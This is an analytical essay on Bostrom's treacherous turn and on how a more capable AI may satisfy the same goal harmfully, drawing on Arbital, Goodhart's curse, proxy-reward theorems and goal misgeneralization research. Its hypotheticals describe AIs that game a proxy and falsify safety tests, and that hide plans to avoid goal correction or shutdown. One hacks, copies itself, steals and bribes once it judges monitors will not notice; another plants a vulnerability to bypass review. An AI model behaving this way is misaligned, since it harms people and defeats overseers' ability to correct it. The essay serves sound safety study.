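# The treacherous turn without prior deception: when a more capable AI finds a harmful way to satisfy the same goal

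## Bostrom's two routes to a treacherous turn

A treacherous turn is a hypothetical event in which an AI that cooperated with people while it was weak becomes dangerous to them once it is strong. The term comes from chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the better-known version, the AI has aims that conflict with ours and hides them until nobody can stop it. Bostrom also describes a version in which the AI has no hidden aims. It behaves well at first because that is the best way it knows to get what it wants, and it turns harmful when it becomes clever enough to find a better way.

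An AI's *final goal* is what it pursues for its own sake. It does everything else, such as earning money or learning skills, because that helps it achieve this goal. Bostrom (2012) had already argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, so a more intelligent AI won't necessarily have a kinder goal.

The wiki on the EA Forum, an effective altruism site, defines *perverse instantiation* as satisfying an AI's goals in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions. John Danaher, who wrote a series of posts on Bostrom's book, explains on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website why programmers might not anticipate this. People have innate and learned filters that keep outlandish methods from occurring to them, and an AI may lack those filters.

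An AI has a *decisive strategic advantage* when it is so powerful that nobody can stop it. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could gain one by being the first.

### The pivot point

Bostrom leads up to the turn with a story in which AI systems gradually come to control trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. Some cause accidents, as when a driverless truck hits oncoming traffic or a drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgment, and engineers build smarter systems. Cars then crash less often, and military robots cause less collateral damage. People conclude from real data that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

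Then a research group builds a more general AI and tests it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. The more intelligent the AI gets, the better it behaves. Anyone still worried has to argue against a long record of false alarms, large industries with money at stake and excellent test results. When the researchers let the AI out, it kills them.

Bostrom's moral is that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". At some "pivot point", a strategy that has worked very well starts to backfire. The people in the story are not being stupid, because the accidents they learned from were failures of competence, which more intelligence does prevent. Past the pivot point, the harm comes from competence, so the earlier trend has little bearing on it.

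In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and increasingly so as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation" and begins to reshape the world according to its own values. The definition does not specify why the AI cooperated earlier.

In what can be called the deceptive route, the AI knows that its aims differ from its programmers' and expects them to shut it down or alter it if they find out, so it behaves well while it builds strength. In a passage that Danaher quotes on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), Bostrom points out that friendly and unfriendly AIs alike have reason to behave well in the box, so good behaviour there is poor evidence of friendliness. The plan doesn't require the AI to survive. If it expects its programmers to build a successor with a similar goal, it might let them terminate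 it, or even malfunction in some reassuring way so that they trust the next system more.

### The sponsor and the electrodes

Bostrom writes that a treacherous turn could also happen if the AI discovers "an unanticipated way of fulfilling its final goal as specified". He gives this discovery route two paragraphs and one example.

In Bostrom's example, an AI's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by pleasing the sponsor in roughly the way its makers intended. It gives helpful answers, shows a delightful personality and makes money. As it becomes more capable it does all this better, and everyone is satisfied. Then it becomes intelligent enough to work out that it could achieve the goal "more fully and reliably" by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. The sponsor may not want to be made happy this way, but the goal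 as specified doesn't include what the sponsor wants. Bostrom writes that the AI will use electrodes if they best achieve its goal.

The goal is the same throughout. Good answers and brain surgery are both means to the sponsor's happiness, and the AI drops the first when it finds that the second works better. (Bostrom assumes an AI that always takes whichever action realises its goal most, with nothing else to hold it back. That is a strong assumption.)

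Before the discovery, the AI is not deceiving anyone about its aims. If asked whether it intends to harm the sponsor, it can truthfully answer no, and a perfect lie detector would clear it. One of the more promising defences against the deceptive route comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Arbital's *Context disaster* quotes at length. He suggests monitoring an AI's thoughts and logging them indelibly to catch the first intention to conceal anything. This would not catch an AI that has not yet had the harmful idea, because it has no such intention. One could instead ask what the AI would do if it were far more capable, but its honest answer would be only as good as its guess about options it has not yet thought of.

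What the AI does after the discovery depends on whether it has a decisive strategic advantage. If it does, any attempt to stop it will fail, so it has no need to hide anything. It can go from sincerely serving people to implanting electrodes in them without ever deceiving anyone. If it lacks that advantage, Bostrom says it "might temporarily conceal its canny new idea" until nobody can resist. Once it starts concealing the idea, it is deceiving people just as an AI on the deceptive route does, although its earlier good behaviour was sincere. He counts both cases as treacherous turns.

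Bostrom leaves out the case where a weak AI has the idea and acts on it at once, because it does not foresee that people will object or does not plan far enough ahead for their objections to matter. For example, it might order surgical equipment and prompt someone to ask why, which would warn the project before a catastrophe happened. A related idea, called the "sordid stumble", grew out of an objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them. In a post with a co-author, Stuart Armstrong states the resulting claim that an AI with bad values will show them before it becomes able to deceive people about them.

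Goertzel was arguing against faked values, but on the discovery route the AI has nothing to fake at first. Whether people get a warning depends on the order in which the AI acquires certain abilities. If it can think of the electrodes before it can predict the sponsor's reaction, it will probably reveal the idea. If it already understands people well when the idea arises, it has reason to keep quiet. And if it is already too powerful to stop, its first visible misstep may come too late for anyone to correct it. Bostrom's example doesn't establish which order is likely, but an AI whose job is to please somebody would presumably learn a lot about that person early on.

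Armstrong and his co-author also complicate the idea of an honest phase with the example of a newsfeed that a company trains to show people stories they will label "unbiased". The system may find that if it places one blatantly biased story among twenty others, some readers will label the twenty unbiased. It gets better at misleading people without ever deciding to lie. The sponsor's AI could be similar, since its delightful personality may include a fair amount of flattery. So the discovery route is free of deception only in the sense that the AI conceals no aim or plan; what it tells people may still be untrue.

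### Where the smile example comes from

The sponsor example is easy to confuse with another of Bostrom's, in which an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. The smile example comes a few pages later, in the section on perverse instantiation, and Wolf-Brenner classifies it the same way in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*. One reason for the confusion is that the later section also has an AI with the goal "make us happy" that puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres. Another is that Bostrom combined the two in a TED talk released in April 2015, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, in which a smile-seeking AI starts out amusing people and ends by putting electrodes in their faces.

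Perverse instantiation concerns what is wrong with the AI's solution, while the treacherous turn concerns when that solution appears. A superintelligence given the smile goal on its first day might paralyse everyone the same day. That would be perverse instantiation without a treacherous turn, because there was never a cooperative period.

Stories about wishes that come true in the wrong way are very old. *Superintelligence 12*, notes for an online reading group on the book, mentions genies and King Midas, and traces the application to AI back to the 1947 story *With Folded Hands*. The smile example goes back to Hibbard (2001), who proposed in *Super-intelligent Machines* that engineers first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values.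 Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, also warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, which might reward it for the deaths of unhappy people.

Yudkowsky attacked the proposal in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his 2008 chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. The relevant lines appear in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later critique of such arguments. A neural network that learns to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a human smile. If it did, a superintelligence with that network for its values might tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

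Hibbard had seen a draft and was annoyed. In a message of June 2006 he complained that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation, since by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser better than human eyes. He added that by 2004 he had moved on to proposing that the machine keep updating its idea of happiness according to whether people agreed with it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) he objected more sharply that Yudkowsky's AI was clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

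This objection to the smiley faces has some force. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008), most of which argues that a machine could learn the wrong concept of a smile. Near the end, though, he grants for the sake of argument that the AI's concept covers exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. The AI would still "appear to work correctly during its childhood", when it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it had its own nanotechnology, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them.

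Yudkowsky's example describes the discovery route six years before *Superintelligence*. In his account, the AI does not pretend at any point. Hibbard's complaint about a brilliant and stupid machine does not apply, because this AI recognises smiles correctly and has found a more effective way to produce them.

A commenter on the post argues that if the AI values every smile equally, the few it gets from its programmers are trivial next to what it could produce later with machinery. Once the AI can see this, its main reason to behave well is to trick the programmers into letting it reach that point. This implies that its sincerity may end well before it discovers how to produce more smiles, because it only needs to know that a stronger version of itself probably could. A long honest phase therefore requires an AI that is good at its job but rather short-sighted about its own future. Bostrom's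 sponsor example is perhaps less exposed to this problem, since an AI has less to gain by waiting when its goal is one person's happiness than when it is as many smiles as possible.

### The dispute over the name

Some sources use "treacherous turn" only for the deceptive route. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the moment when an AI that "has been pretending to be aligned" turns on humanity. Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, also reserves the term for deliberate deception and states that Bostrom used it that way. It lists the discovery route separately as "more options, more problems" and uses "context disaster" for the wider family.

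Arbital is mistaken on that last point. Bostrom's definition doesn't mention pretence, he warns against interpreting the strategic model too narrowly, and he says of the sponsor example that "in either case, we get a treacherous turn". It is understandable that the narrower reading took hold, since most of his discussion concerns strategic behaviour, as does the often-quoted reply to the safety-testing objection. Danaher's summary gives the discovery route one sentence.

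A second LessWrong page on the term stays closer to Bostrom. Besides an AI that fakes friendliness, it describes one that cooperates while weak because trade and coordination serve it best, then stops cooperating when it can get more by other means. That AI has not faked anything either, though it may have known all along that its interests were separate from ours.

The word "treacherous" fits the sponsor's AI better in the sense that applies to ice, which has no intentions but looks safe and holds for a while. Treachery in the ordinary sense does not always need a history of deceit, since a friend who was sincere for years can still betray you for money. But that friend changes sides, while the AI is still trying to make the sponsor happy, as it always was, and never had any loyalty to the sponsor's wishes. If the AI goes on to hide its idea, the ordinary sense applies as well.

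Bostrom's broad usage is helpful because it covers both routes. People who take "treacherous" to mean only lying will test only for lies, and an AI that has not yet thought of the electrodes would pass every such test.

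## Why a larger set of options can make the same goal harmful

The AI's goal in Bostrom's sponsor example never changes, but its behaviour does because its *option set* grows. The option set is all the plans the AI can both think of and carry out at a given time. More intelligence can add a plan to the set, and so can robot arms, money or an internet connection.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an AI has the goal of producing as many smiles as possible. U is the number of smiles it produces. V is how good the result is for people, where zero means no better or worse than if nobody had run the AI.

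| Plan | Smiles (U) | Value to people (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Do useful work | 10 | +10 |
| Paralyse people's facial muscles into a grin | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Stimulate the brain region that controls those muscles | 990 | −1,000 |

While useful work is the only plan available, the AI does it and everyone gains. Once the AI can paralyse people's faces, it does that instead. Useful work is as good as before, but it no longer has the highest score. Adding options can never lower the best available U, because the old plans are still there, but it can lower the V of the plan the AI chooses.

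### Arbital's three conditions

Arbital states the idea semi-formally. U is the function the AI maximises, V is our true values, and zero is the value of not running the AI. Running the AI is beneficial if V ends up above zero and detrimental if it ends up below.

At an early time t, the AI chooses from a narrow set of policies, Π₁, which are the courses of action it can understand and invent. At a later time u, it chooses from a wider set, Π₂. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies with the highest expected U that it has found in each set. Write E_Q for what the programmers expect and E_P for what the AI expects. "More options, more problems", which is Arbital's name for the discovery route, then requires three things:

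- E_Q,t[V | π₁] > 0. At time t, the programmers expect the early policy to be beneficial.
- E_P,t[V | π₁] > 0. At time t, the AI expects the same.
- E_P,u[V | π₂] < 0. At time u, the AI expects its new policy to be detrimental.

In the deceptive route, only the second condition differs. The AI already expects V to end up below zero, because its early policy is to behave well until it is strong and then stop. Arbital also gives a more detailed version that separates V up to time u from V over the whole future, and a deceptive AI expects the first to be positive and the second negative.

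The programmers expect the same thing on both routes, so they can't tell from their expectation which one they are on. The third condition also depends on what the AI itself expects, so the AI may know that people will hate what it is about to do.

The second condition is a little awkward because it assumes that the young AI has some view about V. A system that just counts smiles and has never considered what people value doesn't strictly satisfy either version, but it is closer to the discovery route because it has nothing to hide.

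### Why patches fail one at a time

Suppose the programmers think of the paralysis in advance and forbid it. The AI then moves to the next plan on the list, stimulating the brain region, which produces 1% fewer smiles. Forbidding one plan doesn't change how the others rank, so to get the AI back to useful work, the programmers would have to forbid every plan that scores above 10, including those that nobody has thought of.

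A broader ban on interfering with people's bodies would cover both plans. But someone would have to define "interfering" so that the AI could still help a surgeon, and the AI might then make realistic models of smiling faces instead, if those count toward its goal. Arbital points out that programmers can patch only the failures that appear while the option set is small. If a system needed several patches at that stage, a smarter version will probably fail in a way they missed.

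One could instead permit only plans that resemble ones people have already approved. This seems more promising, because the AI would never search most of the space where the bad plans are. But it requires a definition of "resemble", and a sufficiently capable AI might find a gap in that too.

### Goodhart's curse

So far, the high-scoring plans in the table have been bad by assumption. A larger set of options also contains better ways of doing what people want, so expecting the top-scoring plan to be harmful requires a reason.

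Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* offers one explanation. If an item is worth $10 to every bidder and each bids $10 plus or minus a random error, the winner is probably someone who bid too much. Anyone who chooses among actions by their estimated value has the same problem. Suppose five actions are each worth $10, with estimates that are typically off by $2, and another five are each worth −$20, with estimates that are typically off by $100. About nine times in ten, the action with the highest estimate is one of the bad five. Picking the highest estimate favours large overestimates, even though each estimate is unbiased.

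An AI that maximises U does the same with our values. It looks for options with high U, and U can be high because V is high or because U overstates V. A wider search finds more options of both kinds, and U can overstate V by much more. This can happen even if the AI has no ill will towards anyone.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a small example to show how a flawed measure can look sound. A language model can give three answers to a prompt, with true acceptability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest score. A casual check would find little wrong, because the reward model ranks the two common answers correctly and the worst one turns up only 2% of the time.

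Suppose the language model drafts several answers at random and keeps the highest-scoring one. (This calculation is not in the paper.) With one draft, average acceptability is 0.74. With four drafts it rises to 0.84, because the drafts usually include the best answer. With a hundred drafts it falls to 0.47, because they usually include the worst answer as well. The reward model is the same in all three cases, and only the number of options changes.

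The curse does not always do this much damage. Arbital concedes that nobody has convincingly worked out the exact conditions for it, and gives a counterexample from Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of AI agents. If U and V are jointly normal and positively correlated, picking the highest U is still the best way to get a high V. V will be lower than U suggested, but probably still very high. *The reverse Goodhart problem* makes a similar distinction. It is trivial that maximising a proxy will almost certainly do less for the true goal than maximising that goal directly, but maximising a proxy doesn't always end up harming the true goal.

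According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), when extreme errors become common enough relative to extreme values of the true goal, further optimisation stops helping, and beyond that point it does harm.

The harm also depends on how much there is to lose. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, describes a world where happiness and beauty both matter, resources are limited and the proxy measures only happiness. Maximising the proxy drives beauty to zero and leaves a total value of about 4.25. Someone who started with 3 of each loses, while someone who started with 2 of each gains slightly. The second person avoids a loss because beauty can't go below zero. In the smile table, V can fall to −1,000, and the example would be much less alarming if it couldn't.

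When the losses can be large, a very small error in an AI's goal may be enough to cause them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that controls two railway switches, which can leave the junction in four states. The AI agrees with people about three of them but gives its top score to the fourth, in which the trains collide. The paper proves that in any finite world where people value some states more than others but none as perfect, some proxy that is wrong about only one state is catastrophic, meaning that as the AI's power to optimise grows without limit, the expected result approaches the worst one available. The proof shows only that such a proxy exists, and the paper doesn't establish how likely a real training process is to produce one.

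### Tickling, then heroin

The order in which an AI discovers its options can matter as much as their number. Arbital illustrates this with a deliberately oversimplified story about an AI trained to produce smiles. At first it can only get smiles by doing its tasks well. Then it gains control of some simple robots and learns that tickling people also works. After an unfortunate incident, the programmers alter its goal so that it no longer pursues smiles produced by tickling.

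Later the AI gets better at modelling people, reads Wikipedia and realises that heroin would produce a lot of what it counts as happiness. It also remembers the tickling, and predicts that the programmers would object to heroin and change its goal again, and that its future self would then produce far less happiness. So it gives nobody heroin and behaves as reassuringly as it can until the programmers can no longer interfere.

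This AI starts on the discovery route and ends up on the deceptive one. The tickling gave people a warning, but the AI also learned from it that programmers change a goal when they dislike its results. An AI can therefore learn from an early discovery to conceal the next one.

The incident isn't strictly necessary, because in a longer version of the story the programmers find the first misstep cute and change nothing, and the AI still conceals the heroin plan. The narrow patch matters more. If the programmers had treated the tickling as evidence that counting smiles was the wrong goal, and replaced that goal while the AI was still weak, the AI would have had no heroin plan to hide.

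### How much a safe goal would have to contain

Fables and three-line tables can show that a goal may go wrong in this way, but not how often to expect it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy try to prove something more general. They ask how much information about people's preferences a goal must contain before an extremely capable AI can safely maximise it.

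In this setting, a designer's true reward assigns every possible outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer can't write this reward down exactly, so they give the AI a proxy reward, which they fix before the AI learns about its environment and never revise. Once the AI knows how its environment works, it picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are "consequentialist", meaning they depend only on outcomes and not on how the AI reached them.

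The running example is an AI that manages the software for an electricity grid. It optimizes a proxy based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes improve the proxy score but make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

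Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference points. The "contemporary value" is the best that can be expected from a policy that reflects no knowledge of the environment or of the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is the best that can be expected when a fully capable AI maximises a reward unrelated to anyone's wishes. They expect this to be far worse, because such an AI would rearrange the world to increase that reward. They set a safety threshold between the two values and count anything below it as catastrophic.

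By Theorem 1, performance can reach the threshold only if

bits of information about the true reward in the proxy ≥ D / p.

Here p is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, meaning the average probability that a capable AI could bring that outcome about if it tried. D measures the gap between the safety threshold, s, and a baseline term, b, which is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward behind it:

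D = s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b)).

D grows roughly with the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome. Dividing by p accounts for the chance that this outcome may turn out to be impossible. The designer doesn't know in advance what the AI will be able to do, so the proxy needs a list of about 1/p fallbacks.

If the attainability is one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5 and the baseline term is 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. Bits about preferences are harder to collect than bits in general, since a person who chooses between two answers supplies at most one, but a large company could plausibly collect a few million choices. So with these inputs, the theorem doesn't show that a safe goal is out of reach. However, the bound is a minimum, and making the AI safe might take far more than 0.3 megabytes.

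Marklund and colleagues are much more pessimistic about their coding agent, suggesting that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list of fallbacks might run to millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion depends on far more extreme inputs. D grows very slowly as the baseline term shrinks. Reducing that term from 0.01 to 0.001 raises D only from 2.3 bits to 4. For D to reach a terabyte with the same threshold, the baseline term would need nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point. The term includes half a standard deviation, so even slight variation in how bad the ruined worlds are would rule out a value that small.

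Low attainability is a more plausible reason for the bound to be large. If attainability is one in a trillion, the bound in the worked case rises to about 0.3 terabytes. If an "outcome" is one exact future, down to every entry in a log file, its attainability could easily be that low or lower. But nobody cares about most of those entries, which makes the theorem's most doubtful assumption relevant.

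Theorem 1 treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about any other. In the smile example, telling the AI that paralysing faces is bad would give it no reason to suspect that stimulating the brain is bad too. Under that assumption, each harmful outcome has to be patched separately, almost by definition. Real preferences have much more structure, and machine learning is designed to generalise from examples. The theorem also assumes that knowing what the AI could bring about gives no information about which outcomes are good.

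Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the independence assumption and partly relax it in Theorem 2. They sort outcomes into groups, called cells, so that every outcome in a cell has the same reward and different cells have independent rewards. The AI can then generalise perfectly within a cell but not at all between cells. The bound has the same form, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. This makes p usually higher, so the bound is usually lower.

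They argue that it may not be much lower. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is no more attainable than its members. That assumption is convenient, but a broad cell such as "the grid runs normally and nobody has tampered with the tests" contains a vast number of exact futures, and a capable AI could nearly always reach one of them. With an attainability close to 1, the bound in the worked case drops from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. So the result depends heavily on how finely people's preferences divide up the possible futures, which the theorems can't determine.

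The second reference point has problems of its own. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, November 2026) calls a similar one, from an early version of the March paper, "problematic" because it relies on non-obvious facts about what an AI with an unrelated goal would achieve. The paper's new starting point is the value of not deploying the AI, which is also Arbital's zero. Its new lower reference point is a course of events that is very simple to describe and has no connection to what people want, such as a Minecraft world where every block is random and the player's city is gone. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the starting point but stays far above the lower one.

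The March paper also has a more hopeful result, Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call "Goldilocks' Law". In this theorem, an AI is penalized for straying from the best of the uninformed policies, and a parameter sets how strongly it pursues the proxy despite the penalty. If some of those policies are better than others, then for any information budget, however small, there is a proxy within the budget and a parameter setting with which the AI does better than the contemporary value. A suitably constrained AI can therefore do some good with a very imperfect objective.

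The proof builds its proxy by shrinking the true reward and adding random noise. At a gentle setting, the noise averages out and the weak signal that remains moves the AI slightly towards better policies. This shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not that a company's trained proxy is suitable or which setting to use. A smile counter's errors, for instance, aren't random, since they all favour producing smiles by any means.

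Still, the two theorems together produce the pattern of the discovery route. If the assumptions of Theorem 1 hold and the budget is below its bound, a proxy that helps when optimised mildly leads to catastrophe when a fully capable AI maximises it. Designers control how strongly the proxy is optimised in Theorem 3, whereas on the discovery route only the AI's own limitations constrain it, and nobody has chosen when those limitations will end.

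A designer could also keep updating the proxy as the AI works. Marklund and colleagues recommend studying this approach, which their theorems don't cover. Arbital describes how it might fail. Suppose the designers tell an AI that human values are whatever a certain formula extracts from human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats people's behaviour as evidence, so it listens when someone warns it not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain in detail and learns that the formula implies giving everyone heroin. When people shout "stop!", it no longer learns anything new from them. The formula was wrong from the start, but people had been safe because the AI was uncertain what it implied.

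## How the discovery route relates to goal misgeneralization

In Bostrom's sponsor example, the programmers gave the AI the goal of making the sponsor happy, and the AI pursues that goal from start to finish. The fault lies in the goal they chose, so the example is not a case of goal misgeneralization. But an AI could take the same turn if it had learned the wrong goal even though all its feedback in training was correct. Developers of modern AI systems mostly shape behaviour through training instead of writing goals down, so this possibility deserves as much attention as Bostrom's version.

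### The definition

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term by how a system behaves in a setting it did not meet in training. The system must still be capable of the intended task there, but its behaviour must fail at that task and make sense as the successful pursuit of some other goal. "Capable" means that a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, would get the system to do the task well. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

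The capability condition excludes failures of ability. In one example, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of ability. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still got past every obstacle as it followed the bot, but it collected repeated penalties, which it could observe, and scored far worse than an agent acting at random.

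Shah and colleagues locate the fault by distinguishing three objectives. The *ideal objective* is what the designers want. The *design objective* is what they use to build the system, such as a reward function. The *revealed objective* is the one that best describes the system's behavior. In specification gaming, the design objective differs from the ideal one, so the feedback itself is wrong. In goal misgeneralization, the revealed objective differs from the design objective. The feedback is correct but consistent with several goals, and the system has learned one the designers didn't intend.

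The sponsor's AI acts in line with its design objective even when it uses electrodes, so the case does not meet the definition of goal misgeneralization. The mismatch is between the design objective and the ideal objective.

### When nobody wrote the goal down

This sorting works well when the design objective is a line of code, because anyone can check what reward it would give in any situation, but less well when the reward depends on people's reactions. Suppose programmers reward an AI by merging its useful pull requests, which are proposed changes to a body of code, and they judge every one correctly. Later the AI bribes someone to merge a useless one. If the design objective was "a programmer clicks merge", the AI has achieved it and the specification was flawed. If it was "a programmer honestly judges this useful", the AI has misgeneralized. No bribe came up in training, so both objectives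 would have given the same rewards there. We therefore can't tell from the training which one was the design objective, and the choice between them had no effect on what the AI learned.

*Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests sorting failures by their main cause instead. This may be incorrect rewards in training or the *inductive biases* of the learning method, which are its tendencies to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The bribing AI has misgeneralized by that test, since every reward it received was correct.

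Even this test needs facts that may be hard to get. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave a user detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that it had learned to be informative from innocuous questions and did the same with harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so the raters may have rewarded such answers. One of the model's creators guessed that the ratings on harmful questions were quite noisy, and Shah and colleagues did not settle which explanation was right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can be present at once, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that they often amplify each other.

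### CoinRun and Tree Gridworld

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran competently to the end of the level. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

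The CoinRun agent runs and jumps as well in the test as it did in training, and only the position of the coin changes. By contrast, the sponsor's AI becomes more capable while the sponsor stays the same. CoinRun shows that a wrong goal can go unnoticed under a correct reward, but it isn't evidence that growing ability will expose one.

Tree Gridworld, an experiment by Shah and colleagues, comes closer. An agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid that starts with ten trees, and it gets one point for each tree it chops down. Trees grow back faster when more are standing. By the paper's formula, the chance of a new tree is about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one and one in a million with none. The agent therefore does best by chopping less when trees are scarce. It learns continually, with no resets and no division between training and test. The researchers ran it in 256 parallel copies of the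 environment.

At first the agent acts at random and rarely chops a tree, so the grid stays nearly full and getting better at chopping always increases its reward. "Chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" both fit its experience so far. Then the agent becomes good at chopping, its reward peaks, and it clears every tree in most of the environments. A long period of almost no reward follows. Eventually it learns to leave the last few trees alone, the forests recover, and most environments settle at six to nine trees. In other runs, where the minimum regrowth rate was zero, the agent still wiped out the trees, and they never grew back.

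The agent's own competence, rather than an outside change to the environment, took it to the point where the two goals call for different behaviour. This is much like Bostrom's story of the pivot point, except that the agent had nobody to deceive and only got better at an old plan instead of thinking of a new one. It is debatable whether the agent had the wrong goal or just hadn't yet learned how trees regrow. Shah and colleagues count it as meeting their capability condition because it could chop at a given speed, but it took a long time to learn restraint, which looks at least partly like a gap in ability.

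The recovery depended on the agent receiving correct feedback after the collapse and on the trees being able to grow back. These conditions might not hold after a real catastrophe.

### Suboptimality alignment

The closest match to the discovery route is *suboptimality alignment*, which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They consider trained systems that search for plans and rank them by their own objective, which may differ from the one that training rewarded. Such a system is suboptimality aligned if it has the wrong objective but behaves well because of some limitation, such as missing information, too little computing power or bad reasoning.

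One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans because it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. If it learns that cleaning only moves dirt elsewhere, it will stop cleaning.

Their other example, which they think is perhaps more realistic, is nearly the same as Bostrom's. A system could achieve its objective by a simple strategy that also does what training rewards, or by a complicated one that doesn't. At first the system has found only the simple strategy, so it behaves well. After running for long enough, it finds the complicated one and switches.

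Goal misgeneralization differs from Bostrom's example in where the AI's objective came from. Suppose training rewarded the sponsor's happiness, and the AI learned to pursue it. Hubinger and colleagues would count that AI as aligned with its training objective, even if it used electrodes to make the sponsor happy. Now suppose training rewarded good service, as rated by judges who would never have approved of electrodes, and the AI learned to pursue the sponsor's happiness instead. That AI would be suboptimality aligned. An observer could not tell the two AIs apart at any stage.

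Training may even help preserve the problem. A system that finds the complicated strategy during training scores badly, so training changes it, while a system that doesn't find it keeps its good score and its wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues say training has selected such a system for making mistakes that happen to lead to good results. They present this as a theoretical possibility and did not test it experimentally. Their account also assumes that the system explicitly searches for plans, which Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization does not.

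### The superhuman hacker

Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a wrongly learned goal leads to catastrophe. A company trains an AI to write pull requests. Programmers compare pairs of its attempts, a reward model learns from their choices, and the company trains the AI to score well on that model. The AI also has internet access, which it uses to learn about the world. It does excellent work and soon suggests entire new applications. But its actual goal is to have people click the "merge" button, and so far the best way to get clicks has been to write useful code.

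From its reading, the AI learns that it is a neural network, and that researchers are monitoring it and would shut it down if it did anything catastrophic. It uses this knowledge to develop a better plan for getting clicks. Once it is confident that its overseers won't notice, it hacks into other computers, runs copies of itself there, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to merge whatever it submits. It empties the bank account of anyone who tries to stop it. Shah and colleagues consider the story "quite implausible" as written, but know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

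The AI's good work is sincere until it thinks of the plan. It then begins to conceal its intentions by carrying on with its ordinary work while it waits for a safe moment to act. The hacking comes later. In a more ambitious version of the story, the AI waits until it can dominate the world. The company gets no early warning because the AI already understood its overseers when it thought of the plan.

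Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contains a newer version, in which the developers themselves give the AI more options. The AI has learned the goal of getting its pull requests deployed. Its developers are pleased with its performance, so they give it more permissions and less oversight. It then has other ways to get code deployed, such as planting a vulnerability that later lets it bypass review. This AI was less innocent than the earlier one, since it already took shortcuts when evaluators were unlikely to notice. Its training had also rewarded it for deployed code with subtle flaws, so the specification was faulty as well.

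### Sorting the cases

Where a wrong goal comes from is a separate matter from what brings it into the open.

| What sets off the harm | The specification was wrong | The system learned the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| A new environment | A robot with the goal of collecting dust moves to a home with potted plants and vacuums up the soil | CoinRun |
| A new ability | Bostrom's sponsor and the electrodes | Suboptimality alignment; the superhuman hacker; more loosely, Tree Gridworld |
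| A decision to stop pretending | The smile-seeking AI that hides its heroin plan until nobody can interfere | An AI that knew in training that its goal was unwelcome and behaved well to avoid shutdown |

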